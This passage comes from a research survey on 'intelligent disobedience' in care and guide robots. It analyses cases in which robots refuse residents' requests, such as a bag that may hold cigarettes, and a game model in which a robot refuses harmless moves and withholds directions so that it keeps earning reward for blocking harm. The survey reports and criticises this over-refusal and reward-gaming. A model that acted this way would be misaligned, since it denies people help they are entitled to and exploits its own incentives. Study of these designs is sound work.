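None of the measures directly counts false refusals. The closest is the share of conflicts resolved without disobeying, but a robot could score perfectly on it by talking every resident out of their request.

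### Mohammed's bag

Paster, Rogers and colleagues, including Mirsky and Stone, apply the five steps to a care home in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (2023). Their main character, Mohammed, has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids.

Mohammed asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from the other room. The bag may contain cigarettes. The robot knows three ways to relieve his stress: chewing gum, meditation and smoking. Gum is already in the room, so the robot offers him some. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke.

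In the framework, the standing goal is Mohammed's physical and mental health, and his current goal is to relax. The robot recognises that he plans to smoke, finds that this conflicts with his health, and declines to fetch the bag. It then suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

A simpler robot might well have fetched Mohammed's bag. EthioFetch, one of five entries in the Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) on what a home robot should agree to fetch, is a policy that checks whether the object is safe to deliver and whether the people involved have permission to use it. The bag belongs to Mohammed, and carrying it between rooms is harmless. The errand becomes dangerous only because of what he may do next, so the case depends on plan recognition.

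The consistency check alone does not determine how the robot responds to Mohammed. Paster and colleagues point out that cigarettes could worsen his breathing and that a refusal could worsen his depression. Both responses conflict with the goal of protecting his health, so a strict filter would rule out both, just as Asimov's First Law did with the painkillers. The robot instead chooses its response during mediation, when it looks for the reply that will do him the least harm.

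### The case with numbers

Paster and colleagues give a structured procedure, with no probabilities and no numerical utilities. (The game-theoretic version of the idea, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, came later.) Putting the case into the template from the first section means adding both:

- **State:** what Mohammed wants from the bag. It may be cigarettes, or it may be a phone, a possibility that Paster and colleagues raise when they criticise their own example. The added third possibility, that anything calming would do, stands in for their gum and meditation.
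- **Belief:** added. Before it offers the gum, the robot gives cigarettes a probability of 0.3, the phone 0.2, and "anything calming" 0.5.
- **Instruction:** from the paper. Mohammed asks for the bag and insists after the robot offers gum.
- **Responses:** fetching the bag, refusing because of the smoking rule, and refusing with alternatives all come from the paper. Asking him what he needs from the bag is an addition to the case, although the framework allows for clarifying questions.
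- **Utilities:** added.

Suppose Mohammed would turn down the gum and insist on the bag with a probability of 0.9 if he wanted either the cigarettes or the phone, and 0.1 if anything calming would do. Once he insists, Bayes' rule gives

P(cigarettes) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.54.

The probability that he wants the phone rises to 0.36, and the probability that he wants "anything calming" falls to 0.10. His insistence is good evidence that he wants something in the bag, but it is no evidence about which thing, so cigarettes are still one and a half times as likely as the phone.

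The robot in the paper has no hypothesis involving a phone. If we remove the phone from this model and scale up the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1, his insistence raises the probability of cigarettes from 0.375 to 0.84. The robot assigns cigarettes such a high probability because it has no other explanation for his behaviour.

The next table shows each response's utility in each state and its average utility, weighted by the probabilities 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. These values rest on the assumptions that a refusal ends the conversation, asking a question lowers utility by 0.5, and Mohammed answers truthfully.

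| Response | Cigarettes | Phone | Anything calming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bag | −10 | 4 | 2 | −3.76 |
| Refuse, citing the smoking rule | −4 | −4 | −2 | −3.80 |
| Refuse and offer alternatives | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1.96 |
| Ask what he needs, then respond | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

Asking is clearly best. He might say "my phone" to get his cigarettes, but asking is still better than refusing and offering alternatives unless he would lie about the cigarettes nearly half the time.

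A robot whose hypotheses leave out the phone gains nothing by asking. Refusing with alternatives is at least as good as any other action in both of the states it considers possible, so his answer could not change what it does. The robot therefore has no reason to ask the question that would reveal its mistake. The missing hypothesis makes it too disobedient, as a missing feature did in the half-cup of tea example in the previous section.

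Paster and colleagues say the robot should be "certain enough" of the objectives before it overrides the request, but don't say how certain is enough. With these utilities, a robot that cannot ask should refuse with alternatives whenever cigarettes are more than seven-eighths as likely as the phone, so it would refuse even if the phone were slightly more likely.

That threshold depends heavily on the −10 assigned to fetching the cigarettes. If that value were −6, fetching the bag would be worth −1.60 on average, which is better than refusing with alternatives. A designer who let Mohammed decide how good or bad a cigarette is for him might use a positive value.

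### Privacy, autonomy, transparency and safety

Paster and colleagues name four values that can conflict when a care robot fetches things such as medication, wallets or medical records. One is privacy, which matters when a resident asks for something that belongs to another resident or to the staff. Another is safety, for example when someone asks for a knife outside the kitchen or dining room. They find it harder to say what the robot should do when a resident with a mental condition asks for a knife in the dining room, where people normally use one.

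Transparency, which requires the robot to explain its refusals, can conflict with privacy, because an honest explanation may reveal something about another resident. For example, if a robot says it won't bring a folder because the folder contains a neighbour's test results, it reveals that the neighbour has been tested.

Safety and privacy can also conflict over Mohammed's own bag. The robot could look inside for cigarettes instead of relying on his word. But it would then be searching his belongings, whereas the paper's examples of privacy concern other people's property.

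Paster and colleagues say that a care system should respect personal autonomy and that this may conflict with intelligent disobedience. For example, they say an explicit refusal to bring cigarettes might be "face-threatening", a term from politeness research for speech that damages a person's standing. This concern is mostly about how the robot refuses, but even a tactful refusal would leave Mohammed without his bag.

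Tact can also make a refusal less transparent. In their sample replies, the robot tells a visitor that "it is not allowed to smoke here". For Mohammed, a resident with depression, they suggest a gentler reply that apologises and lists other ways to relax. They present this as giving him a reason, but it doesn't, so he would learn less about the refusal than the visitor would.

The omission matters if he only wanted his phone. When told that smoking is against the rules, he could reply that he wasn't going to smoke. Suppose this correction raises the value of the blunt refusal in the phone state from −4 to 3. The blunt refusal's average value then rises from −3.80 to −1.28, which is better than the gentle refusal's. A robot that gives its reason lets the person correct it, so the best reply might both state the rule and offer the alternatives.

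*Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of robots in senior-living communities, describes a form of mediation that leaves fewer decisions to the robot. If a resident with diabetes asks for a piece of candy, the robot tells her it has to check with a caregiver. It can also ask the caregiver how to handle similar requests in future. In Mohammed's case, a caregiver might know that he keeps his phone in the bag, but he would then need staff permission to get his own belongings.

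### What the framework leaves open

Paster and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including that the framework has no ethics of its own, so its designers must decide when and how the robot should disobey. This also makes the framework flexible, which they count as a strength. If a designer made respect for residents' choices a strict standing goal and gave health less weight, the same five steps could lead the robot to fetch the bag.

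Mirsky and Stone also assume that the robot and the person cooperate fully and share the same values, though they concede that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if he were free to choose. This assumption matters most because intelligent disobedience depends on it. In their comparison with rebel agents, they classify intelligent disobedience as an altruistic form of rebellion, which serves the handler's interests. If Mohammed would still rather smoke after thinking about his lungs, the refusal may serve the home's rules or somebody else's idea of his welfare, and is harder to call an extension of his own wishes.

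The framework's five steps don't determine whose goals count, or by how much, when several people have different goals. A caregiver might tell the robot to keep the bag away from Mohammed while he is asking for it, and a roommate with asthma might also have an interest in whether he gets it.

Paster and colleagues also admit that the robot's success depends on its beliefs, as the forgotten phone shows. They say that programmers can build each step separately, which lets researchers work on one part at a time, but this advantage could make the problem worse. If plan recognition passes on only its best guess, the consistency check will treat a plan with a probability of 0.54 as certain. To avoid this, plan recognition would have to pass on every plausible plan with its probability.

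The process also stops too early. Mirsky and Stone note that accounts of rebel agents include carrying out the rebellion and dealing with its aftermath, and that the five steps hardly cover either. After the refusal, Mohammed may walk to the other room himself, ask a visitor to get the bag, or stop talking to the robot. Each of these affects his health, so a robot that predicts only his immediate reaction will misjudge the effects of its refusal.

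Paster and colleagues proposed three ways to test the approach. The first is a computer simulation containing Mohammed's personal information, in which the robot reports whether it would fetch the bag. The second is an online game in which one participant plays the resident and another the robot, and both have the resident's medical profile. The researchers would measure how long the pair took to resolve a request and how satisfied the "resident" was. In the third, people would act out the scene in person and then fill in a questionnaire about the robot.

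No results from these tests appear to have been published. An undated list of *open projects* from Mirsky's laboratory still includes the question of when and how a guide robot should disobey, but it contains no care-home experiment. The proposed simulation would have left out much of the difficulty anyway, because its programmers could specify both the standing goals and what Mohammed wants. In the games, people would judge which replies were good, but they would be pretending to be ill.

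### How much control the robot takes

The framework doesn't define how far a robot may go once it decides to disobey. Mirsky addressed this in 2025 with a scale adapted from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. In this scale, "autonomy" means the machine's ability to make decisions without a person.

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** A factory arm repeats a fixed series of movements. It cannot disobey, although it may appear to when a motor fails.
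- **Level 1, support.** The machine helps with what the person is doing, as a grammar checker does when it suggests corrections.
- **Level 2, occasional autonomy.** The machine handles well-defined tasks and can ignore a command. A robotic vacuum refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path.
- **Level 3, limited autonomy.** The machine can take control from a person for a short time. A surgical robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses the stitching that a human operator is doing.
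- **Level 4, full autonomy under constraints.** The machine runs itself and disobeys by breaking one of its limits. A warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosive materials away from a fire.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** There are no instructions left to override, so the machine can disobey only by rejecting its mission. A system that manages a farm switches to a crop outside its original mission.

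The boundaries between levels are not always clear. At Level 1, Mirsky lets the user decide whether to accept a correction. Yet one Level 1 example is a grammar checker that corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, which looks more like Level 2.

On this scale, offering Mohammed gum would be Level 1, refusing to fetch the bag would be Level 2, and taking the bag out of his hands would be Level 3. Bringing him a cigarette because his distress had become dangerous would come closest to Level 4, and the robot would then be obeying Mohammed but disobeying the home's ban.

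The scale shows how much control the robot takes, not how much harm it does or whether it is right. A Level 2 refusal that leaves Mohammed miserable all evening could hurt him more than a Level 3 intervention that moves his hand away from a hot pan. A designer therefore still needs something like the utilities above to decide when the robot should act at any level.

Mirsky expects high-level disobedience to be riskier in fields such as surgery, education and mental health than in driving. A car has a clear destination, traffic laws and reliable sensor data, whereas the other fields have complicated goals, vague rules and sparse or slow feedback, which gives designers reason to err towards compliance. Mohammed has depression, so his case falls at least partly in this riskier group. Mirsky also recommends studying disobedience first in fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, but Mohammed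 may not share the robot's goals.

### One instruction or the whole plan

Mirsky also separates intelligent disobedience from earlier work on "command rejection" by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz. A robot that can reject commands decides whether to carry out a particular command, while an intelligently disobedient robot also considers the plan behind the command and how that plan affects its standing mission. For example, a guide robot may determine that it can take the next turn safely but that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. If it proposes another route before turning, it can still get her to her destination.

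In the MDP from the first section, the turn has a good immediate reward R but leads to a state with a low value V. The two approaches differ partly in how far ahead the robot looks, since, as Mirsky acknowledges, Briggs and Scheutz's procedure already accounted for competing goals and the expected consequences of complying.

Looking further ahead makes the robot more dependent on its predictions. The dangerous crossing will probably still be there when the handler reaches it, but Mohammed could take out his cigarettes and put them away again without lighting one. Looking further ahead also gives the robot more time to use milder responses. In Mirsky's example, the robot can suggest the other route while its handler is still free to choose, instead of waiting until the kerb and refusing to cross.

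## Intelligent disobedience as a game between person and robot

A person who lives with a robot that sometimes refuses will learn when it refuses, and may change what she asks for. A robot that predicts this may choose its refusals differently. Game theory studies choices like these, where each side's best move depends on what the other will do. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Benedikt Hornig and Reuth Mirsky apply it to a guide dog and its handler. In their game, the person proposes an action and the robot can stop her, which reverses the order of the off-switch game, where the robot announces a plan and the person can stop it.

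### The rules

Hornig and Mirsky use a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move and responds. Moving first is usually an advantage, but in this game the follower decides whether anything happens.

The game is a tuple ⟨S, A_L, A_F, T, u_L, u_F⟩:

- S is the set of states.
- A_L(s) is the set of actions the person can propose in state s. It has three parts: A_g, the actions that take her straight to her goal; A_h, the actions that harm her; and A_o, everything else.
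- A_F is the robot's choice: obey or disobey.
- T is the transition rule. If the robot obeys, the proposed action leads to a new state s′. If it disobeys, the two of them stay in s. Nothing depends on chance.
- u_L and u_F are the payoffs to the person and the robot.

The robot can tell whether an action will take the person straight to her goal, be merely unhelpful or cause harm. The person can recognise only the first kind. Unhelpful and harmful actions form a single information set for her, which is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when she has to choose.

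The game ends when she reaches her goal or comes to harm. The payoffs for one proposal are as follows.

| She proposes | If the robot obeys | If the robot disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| An action that reaches her goal | Person 1, robot 0 | Person 0, robot −1 |
| A harmful action | Person −1, robot −1 | Person 0, robot 1 |
| Anything else | Person 0, robot 0 | Person 0, robot −1 |

The definition of the game gives no figure for the robot's payoff when it obeys a harmful proposal, so the −1 comes from a later part of the paper. In the threshold rule from the first section, K is 1 when the robot refuses a harmless instruction. A justified refusal carries no penalty and earns the robot a point, which matters a great deal once the game has more than one step.

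### A single proposal

The game can be solved by working backward from the robot's reply. If the person proposes something harmful, the robot scores 1 for disobeying and −1 for obeying. For any other proposal, it scores −1 for disobeying and 0 for obeying. The robot therefore blocks harmful proposals and allows all others.

The person can work this out too. If no available action reaches her goal, she gets 0 whatever she proposes, since the robot will keep her from harm. Any way of choosing, even at random, is then in equilibrium with the robot's strategy, meaning neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. If some action reaches her goal, she proposes it, the robot obeys, and the payoffs are 1 for her and 0 for the robot.

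Hornig and Mirsky contradict themselves about unhelpful but harmless actions. They write that when a goal-reaching action exists, the robot should disobey "harmful and all other actions", but under the formula in the same sentence, the robot obeys those other actions. The formula fits the payoffs, since the robot loses a point for refusing a harmless action. It also fits their conclusion, where the robot obeys whenever the proposal is not harmful.

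The slip makes no difference in a game with a single proposal, because the person goes straight for her goal. It would matter a lot in a longer game. There, "other" actions include every step towards a goal more than one step away, so a robot that refused them all would never let a resident leave her room.

### Longer walks and safety traps

For a game of several steps, Hornig and Mirsky argue by induction, assuming that both players know how to play the shorter games that remain after each step. A person one step from her goal can keep proposing that step for as long as she likes. The robot loses a point each time it refuses and none when it obeys, so it gives in. From two steps away, she can propose actions that may bring her within one step and rely on the robot to block any that would hurt her. Working back in this way, they conclude that if the goal is reachable from the start, the pair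 will reach it in a finite number of steps.

If the goal isn't reachable, the pair are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. The robot can keep the person safe there indefinitely, but she will never reach the goal.

The robot benefits from safety traps because it earns another point each time it blocks a harmful proposal from the person, and the game never ends. Hornig and Mirsky recognise this conflict of interest but argue that the person can avoid it by proposing only actions aimed at her goal.

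A small map puts that argument to the test. Suppose a robot is escorting a resident with poor sight from the landing outside her room to lunch. (The map and its numbers are illustrative.)

| State | What she can propose |
|---|---|
| Landing (start) | Left to the corridor (harmless); right to the lobby (harmless); straight on, down the stairs (harmful) |
| Corridor | Through the door to the dining room (reaches the goal); out onto an icy fire escape (harmful) |
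| Lobby | Sit and wait (harmless); down the back stairs (harmful) |
| Dining room | Nothing; she has arrived |
| Foot of the stairs | Nothing; she has fallen |

The lobby door locks behind them, so the lobby is a safety trap with one state. On the landing, none of the three directions takes her straight to the dining room, so under the rules of the game she can't tell them apart. Suppose she picks one at random each time, and does the same in the lobby. In the corridor she recognises the dining-room door and asks for it.

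Hornig and Mirsky leave out discounting for simplicity, which makes the robot's total in a trap infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of harmful proposals is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

In the lobby she asks for the stairs only half the time, so being there is worth 5 to the robot.

Now suppose she is on the landing and says "left". If the robot obeys, she will soon be at lunch and it will earn nothing. If it refuses, it loses a point, but she will choose again, and her next proposal may be the stairs or the lobby. Let V be the value to the robot of being on the landing before she speaks. If it refuses left, allows right and blocks the stairs, then

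V = ⅓(−1 + 0.9V) + ⅓(0.9 × 5) + ⅓(1 + 0.9V),

which gives V = 3.75. Refusing left is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.75, or about 2.4, and obeying is worth 0. So the robot refuses to take her left every time she asks, and takes her right as soon as she suggests it. She always ends up in the lobby, although lunch was two harmless steps away. To her, the refusal to go left looks exactly like the refusal to go down the stairs.

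A resident who knew the building could escape this by repeating "left" until the robot gave in. But under the rules she can recognise only an action that reaches her goal immediately, so she doesn't know which direction to insist on. If she picked one at random and stuck to it, she would get to lunch one time in three. The proof that the pair always reach a reachable goal therefore seems to assume she knows more than the rules allow.

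### Paying a robot to block harm

The problem is that the robot earns a point for each block. Suppose instead that blocking a harmful action earns it 0 and allowing one still loses it 1 point. The robot still blocks the stairs, because 0 is better than −1, and still obeys harmless proposals. But it now gains nothing from the lobby, so it has no reason to keep her out of the corridor. On the landing it lets her go left or right, whichever she proposes first, and she gets to lunch half the time instead of never.

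Half the time is still a poor result. The robot no longer seeks out traps, but it doesn't avoid them either, since it would lose a point for refusing to go right. One remedy is to reward the robot when she reaches her goal. On this map, with the same discount factor, the reward has to be more than about 2.6 before the robot will refuse to enter the lobby and wait for her to say "left". A designer could also classify entering the lobby as harmful, which works without this reward, but only for traps the designer has found in advance.

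Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in the robot needing no reward for reaching the goal, because it can then focus on safety without knowing where the person is going. This seems right for a building without traps, but if there are traps, a robot that knows nothing about the goal cannot tell the corridor from the lobby.

The bonus for blocking is worse still when the resident is confused. Suppose she is in the corridor and sometimes asks for the fire escape instead of the dining room. If more than five in nine of her requests are for the fire escape, the robot refuses to let her in to lunch, because it expects a higher payoff from keeping her in the corridor and blocking those requests. Without the bonus, it lets her in the first time she asks for the dining room. The paper's payoffs would thus make the robot least helpful to people who often propose dangerous things, including some of those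 care robots are meant to help.

*When Robots Say No* also includes a bonus for refusing a risky command. Its reward function penalizes every refusal and rewards progress on the task, so the robot can earn reward by advancing the task as well as by blocking harm.

### From the game to two decision problems

To let robots learn the game by trial and error, Hornig and Mirsky translate it into an MDP for the robot and a POMDP for the person, who can't see which actions are harmful. Both models have the same states, starting point and transition rule, and take their rewards from the payoff table.

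Hornig and Mirsky point out that an MDP always has an optimal policy, and suggest using this to check the game's equilibria by experiment. The robot's problem is an MDP only while the person's way of choosing stays fixed, as it did on the landing. If she and the robot learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve, and their learning may never settle.

The paper proposes the model as a testbed for learning algorithms and for studies of how people react when a machine overrules them. It reports no experiments of either kind, and none appears to have followed since March 2026.

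The translation relies on an "operation protocol", a rule that combines two agents' choices into one effect on the world. The idea comes from *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024), which gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that can allow or restrict a lane change. If another vehicle is alongside, the car restricts the lane change and stays in its lane however the driver turns the wheel. In the game, the robot likewise allows the person's action by obeying and restricts it by disobeying.

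Unlike the robot in the game, Avraham and Mirsky's car doesn't know how the other agent makes decisions. The driver is a "black box" whose habits it has to learn. Avraham and Mirsky let the machine ask for advice, with a penalty for asking, and compared two kinds of adviser. A "teacher" knows the whole system and can recommend an action that looks wrong now but leads to a better result later, while an "expert" knows only its own part. In tests on abstract problems and a simulated lunar lander, asking could greatly improve learning, but an adviser with partial knowledge could also make performance worse. In the locked-door example, a nurse who knows about the door would be a teacher. The resident could tell the robot what she means to do next, but not that it leads to a trap.

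### What happens after a block

After a robot refuses a command, the person and robot need a way to get moving again. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a powered wheelchair that uses spoken prompts for this. Its camera checks for obstacles ahead and to either side, and the chair blocks the joystick only in unsafe directions. If the chair has been stopped for about two seconds, it works out which side has more free space and says "try turning left" or "try turning right", repeating the prompt every five seconds.

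Only two people with cognitive impairments completed the trials. With the system, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they didn't finish the course any faster. How and colleagues also review a study of an earlier wheelchair, CARMEN, with 18 mostly older adults. Some of them could not complete a household course when the chair only prevented collisions, which is about as close as the evidence comes to a safety trap in real life. Everyone completed the course when the chair shared the steering, although people with high cognitive ability may have resisted the help.

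Robots without a human passenger can get stuck in the same way. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) describes a planner for several robots that corrects any movement likely to break a safety constraint. The paper notes that these corrections can deadlock the robots, and one of its remedies is an extra constraint that requires progress towards the next waypoint. Under a comparable rule in the game, the robot would treat a step into the lobby as a failure, because nobody can reach lunch from there.

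A robot can also alter an instruction instead of blocking it. Many shared-control systems take a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's own, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the person steers to the left of a pillar and the robot to the right, the average can take them into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety filter after this blending, so that the robot arm avoids obstacles while following the operator as closely as it can. In a virtual-reality study, participants who used shared control with the filter felt safer, trusted the system more and reported less interference than when they controlled the arm alone. A small correction to a movement may not feel like disobedience, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for a request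 for painkillers.

### Other rules for when to step in

The robot in the game needs to know only whether an action is harmful. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a different test, which also doesn't require guessing what the person wants. A "copilot" replaces the person's action only if its own action would be better for every goal the person might have.

The paper proves that this rule does not make a near-perfect pilot perform worse, and that a very poor pilot does at least as well with it as the copilot would alone. In a lunar-lander simulation, eight people controlled the craft better with the rule than without it. They also felt more in control than with a copilot that adjusted every move, and preferred the new system.

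On the landing, this copilot would keep the resident off the stairs because falling serves none of her likely goals. It would let her go to the lobby if she might want to sit there quietly. It would also fetch Mohammed's bag if a cigarette was on the list of things he might want, because fetching the bag would then be the best action for one of his possible goals. The rule protects the person's choice without assigning it a numerical value, but whoever writes the list of goals decides what the robot can stop.

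Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, judge each override by what the person will do afterwards. An AI can overrule a chess player only a limited number of times. The gain from playing move a in position s is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the result to expect if she plays on alone, and Q(s, a) is the result if the AI makes this one move and she then plays on alone. A brilliant move is little use to a player who can't follow it up. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, overrides chosen in this way significantly improved the results of weak and middling players. For strong players, they worked as well as the moves of a top chess engine.

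Under this rule, the robot would intervene at a different place on the resident's walk. Suppose it can overrule her once, and she otherwise chooses as before. If lunch counts as 1 and a fall as −1, her expected score from the landing without help is −⅓, because the lobby also ends in a fall sooner or later. Steering her left raises that to 1, a gain of 4/3. One override in the lobby gains nothing, since it only postpones the fall. This robot would therefore step in on the landing, before she was in any danger, whereas the robot in Hornig and Mirsky's game would wait for her in the lobby and collect a point for each rescue.

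The person can also step in. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the robot acts on its own and the human supervisor may take over. In the model, a threshold based on how inclined the supervisor is to override determines when taking over is worthwhile.

### A fixed world, a perfect robot and two replies

Hornig and Mirsky assume that the surroundings never change, though they acknowledge that a real guide dog's surroundings usually do. This assumption excludes the most familiar case, in which a guide dog refuses to cross because a car is coming and the danger passes in a few seconds. In the game, disobeying returns the pair to the same state, so the car is still coming the next time the handler asks to cross. The game also cannot represent a nurse unlocking the lobby door, after which the lobby would no longer be a trap.

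They also assume that the robot always knows which proposals are harmful, and warn that a fallible robot makes safety traps especially dangerous. If the resident in the lobby keeps asking for the stairs, even a robot that wrongly gives in to only one harmful request in a hundred is more likely than not to have let her go by the 69th request.

The simulation in *When Robots Say No* gives the robot only a noisy estimate of risk. After training with each of four learning methods, the robot refused 14 to 17 times per episode, and fewer than 2% of risky commands ended in harm. With unfamiliar simulated people and disturbances such as extra noise, it refused 25 to 31 times per episode, yet 8% to 11% of risky commands ended in harm. Refusals and harm can't increase together like this in a game where the robot is always right.

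The game also defines a harmful action in advance as one that the person herself would count as a loss, so she and the robot can disagree about the facts but never about what is good for her. If Mohammed would rather smoke, smoking isn't harmful in this sense, and the game gives the robot no reason to stop him. The game doesn't include harm to other people.

The last limit is that the robot can only obey or disobey, though Hornig and Mirsky mention that an extension could let it choose another action. The robot in *When Robots Say No* has seven responses, including four styles of refusal, a clarifying question and a proposed alternative. Removing the clarifying question and the proposed alternative raised the share of risky commands that ended in harm from 1.7% to 5.0%. The robot's F1 score, which falls when it refuses without good reason or fails to refuse when it has one, dropped from 0.81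 to 0.46.

If the robot told the resident on the landing that the dining room is to the left, she would know which direction to insist on, and the robot would have to give in. But under the original payoffs it would not tell her, because it gains 3.75 from her confusion and nothing from her getting to lunch. Letting the robot speak helps only if the designer also rewards it for her arrival.

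## Tests an instruction must pass and rules with exceptions

A resident would have to follow a sum of discounted rewards to understand why the robot on the landing refused to take her left. Some researchers prefer to base refusals on written conditions that a nurse or relative can read and dispute before the robot starts work.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction to do something, X, must meet before a robot accepts it:

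1. Knowledge. The robot knows how to do X.
2. Capacity. It is physically able to do X.
3. Goal priority and timing. It is able to do X right now.
4. Social role and obligation. Its role obliges it to do X.
5. Normative permissibility. Doing X violates no normative principle, such as a rule against causing harm.

Linguists call such requirements felicity conditions. A listener may understand a request and still refuse it, because understanding and agreeing are separate steps.

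A robot that fails on knowledge or capacity cannot comply, so its "no" is not a refusal in the sense used here. Timing is a mixed case. A robot with a tray in its only hand has to wait, whereas the nurse robot that left one patient's water to attend to a cardiac arrest chose to. With the last two conditions, a robot that could comply decides whether it should. Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one line of logic:

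obl(robot, φ) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬φ) → goal(robot, φ)

Here φ is what the person wants done, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Obligations depend on the role of the person asking. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation unless the goal is on a reserved list, in which case only an administrator's wish does. The robot has permission to leave φ undone if φ is unsafe, meaning that it could possibly harm any agent, including the robot. No other principle gives this permission.

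Suppose a nursing home treats residents as the robot's supervisors but puts medicine on the reserved list. When a resident asks for her painkillers, her request creates no obligation, and the robot declines without checking the dispenser log. If medicine is not on the list, her request does create an obligation, but the robot still declines because a second dose could harm her.

The word "possibly" makes this test much stricter than the threshold rule in the first section, under which the robot fetched the tablets at a risk of 0.04. Here, the robot refuses if it can derive any harm from its rules. It would also refuse to carry hot tea if its rules mentioned scalds. The principle only allows the robot to decline, but the robot has no other way of adopting the goal, so in practice it declines whenever the principle allows it to.

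### At the edge of a table

In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table. A person tells it to sit down and then to stand up, and it does both. When she tells it to walk forward, it accepts the goal and starts a routine that first reads its sonar. The sonar detects no surface ahead, so the routine stops and the robot says there is no support in front of it.

She repeats the command. This time the robot doesn't start the routine at all, because it now believes the support is missing, which makes walking forward unsafe under its rules. It answers, "But, it is unsafe." She promises to catch it, and it says "Okay". When she gives the command a third time, it walks forward.

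The robot can change course because its rule about edges allows exceptions. It treats walking forward with no support ahead as possibly harmful unless it knows of an exception, and her promise provides one. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, describes two companion demonstrations. In one, a person directs the robot into a wall that she knows isn't solid. In the other, the robot refuses because the person has no authority over it. Ackerman points out that when a robot gives its reason for refusing, people can provide whatever is needed to meet the failed condition, as Mohammed could then have done.

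The robot takes her promise at face value, though. Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that people can trick a robot that has moral rules, even in simple settings, so it will need sophisticated reasoning to avoid behaving unethically. In Scheutz's 2016 Robohub essay, *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’*, a child pretends to play catch with a robot and then ducks, so the ball flies out of an open window. A resident could exploit the same weakness by falsely telling the robot that the nurse had approved a second dose. Designers could have the robot accept exceptions to some rules only from certain people, or ring the nurse, but they would then have more rules to write and check.

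Scheutz's essay also describes a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer. None of the five checks clearly catches this mistake. The robot can run the machine, the owner is entitled to ask, and a second wash harms nobody. To object, the robot would have to compare the instruction with the owner's goal, which Mirsky and Stone's framework handles through plan recognition.

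Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for each kind of failure by hand and presented their demonstrations as a proof of concept. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, describe four later dialogues in which fully autonomous robots reject commands and justify themselves. They argue that a robot can be transparent only if it has access to the reasoning that led to its decision. Without that access, it can still produce a plausible explanation afterwards, but the explanation may not be true. They add that robots can admit mistakes and turn down requests without making excuses because they have no social standing to lose. The resident can still lose standing, and Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a rejection matters as well as its grounds.

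In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn against calling every departure from a command disobedience, since a machine may simply fail to conform. They argue that true disobedience requires some understanding of the command being violated. The robot on the table plausibly meets this standard, because it represents what the person wants and declines to do it. The case is much weaker for the action shield on Kim and colleagues' robot guide dog, because it blocks risky moves whether or not anybody ordered them.

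It is debatable how much understanding is enough. The table robot represents "walk forward" only as a symbol for having moved one metre. But whether a robot represents the command matters in practice, because a robot that doesn't can stop but can't tell the resident what was wrong with her request.

### Writing rules with the people they affect

Briggs and Scheutz chose the principles for their demonstration themselves, but in a care home many more people would want a say in choosing them. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for turning broad principles into rules for a particular robot. These are called SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. The paper's example is a robot that helps a person get dressed and monitors their well-being. The robot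 can understand speech, talk, open and close the curtains, and call a support team.

Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers work through five stages together:

1. They choose the principles that matter in the setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. They find a practical stand-in for each principle and link it to something the robot can do. Consent can stand in for autonomy, for example, and the robot's speech recogniser can register it. These links suggest preliminary rules.
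3. They look for situations in which following a preliminary rule would damage one of the principles.
4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation and write an exception, which Townsend and colleagues call a defeater.
5. They label the extended rule, estimate its impact, and take it back to the third stage in case the exception has caused a new problem.

The search for exceptions stops when further ones no longer seem to add anything. Townsend and colleagues don't rank the principles in advance, because they think privacy may outweigh autonomy in one situation but not in another. They don't expect everyone to agree, but they think the consultation makes the rules legitimate anyway.

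The curtain rule is an example of this procedure. It starts with autonomy, so the robot opens the curtains when the person asks. But she may be undressed, and people outside could see in, so the group adds an exception. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. The exception protects her privacy but reduces her control over her own room.

The refusal may upset her badly, so the group adds a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. Preventing psychological harm then takes priority over privacy, and she also gets what she asked for.

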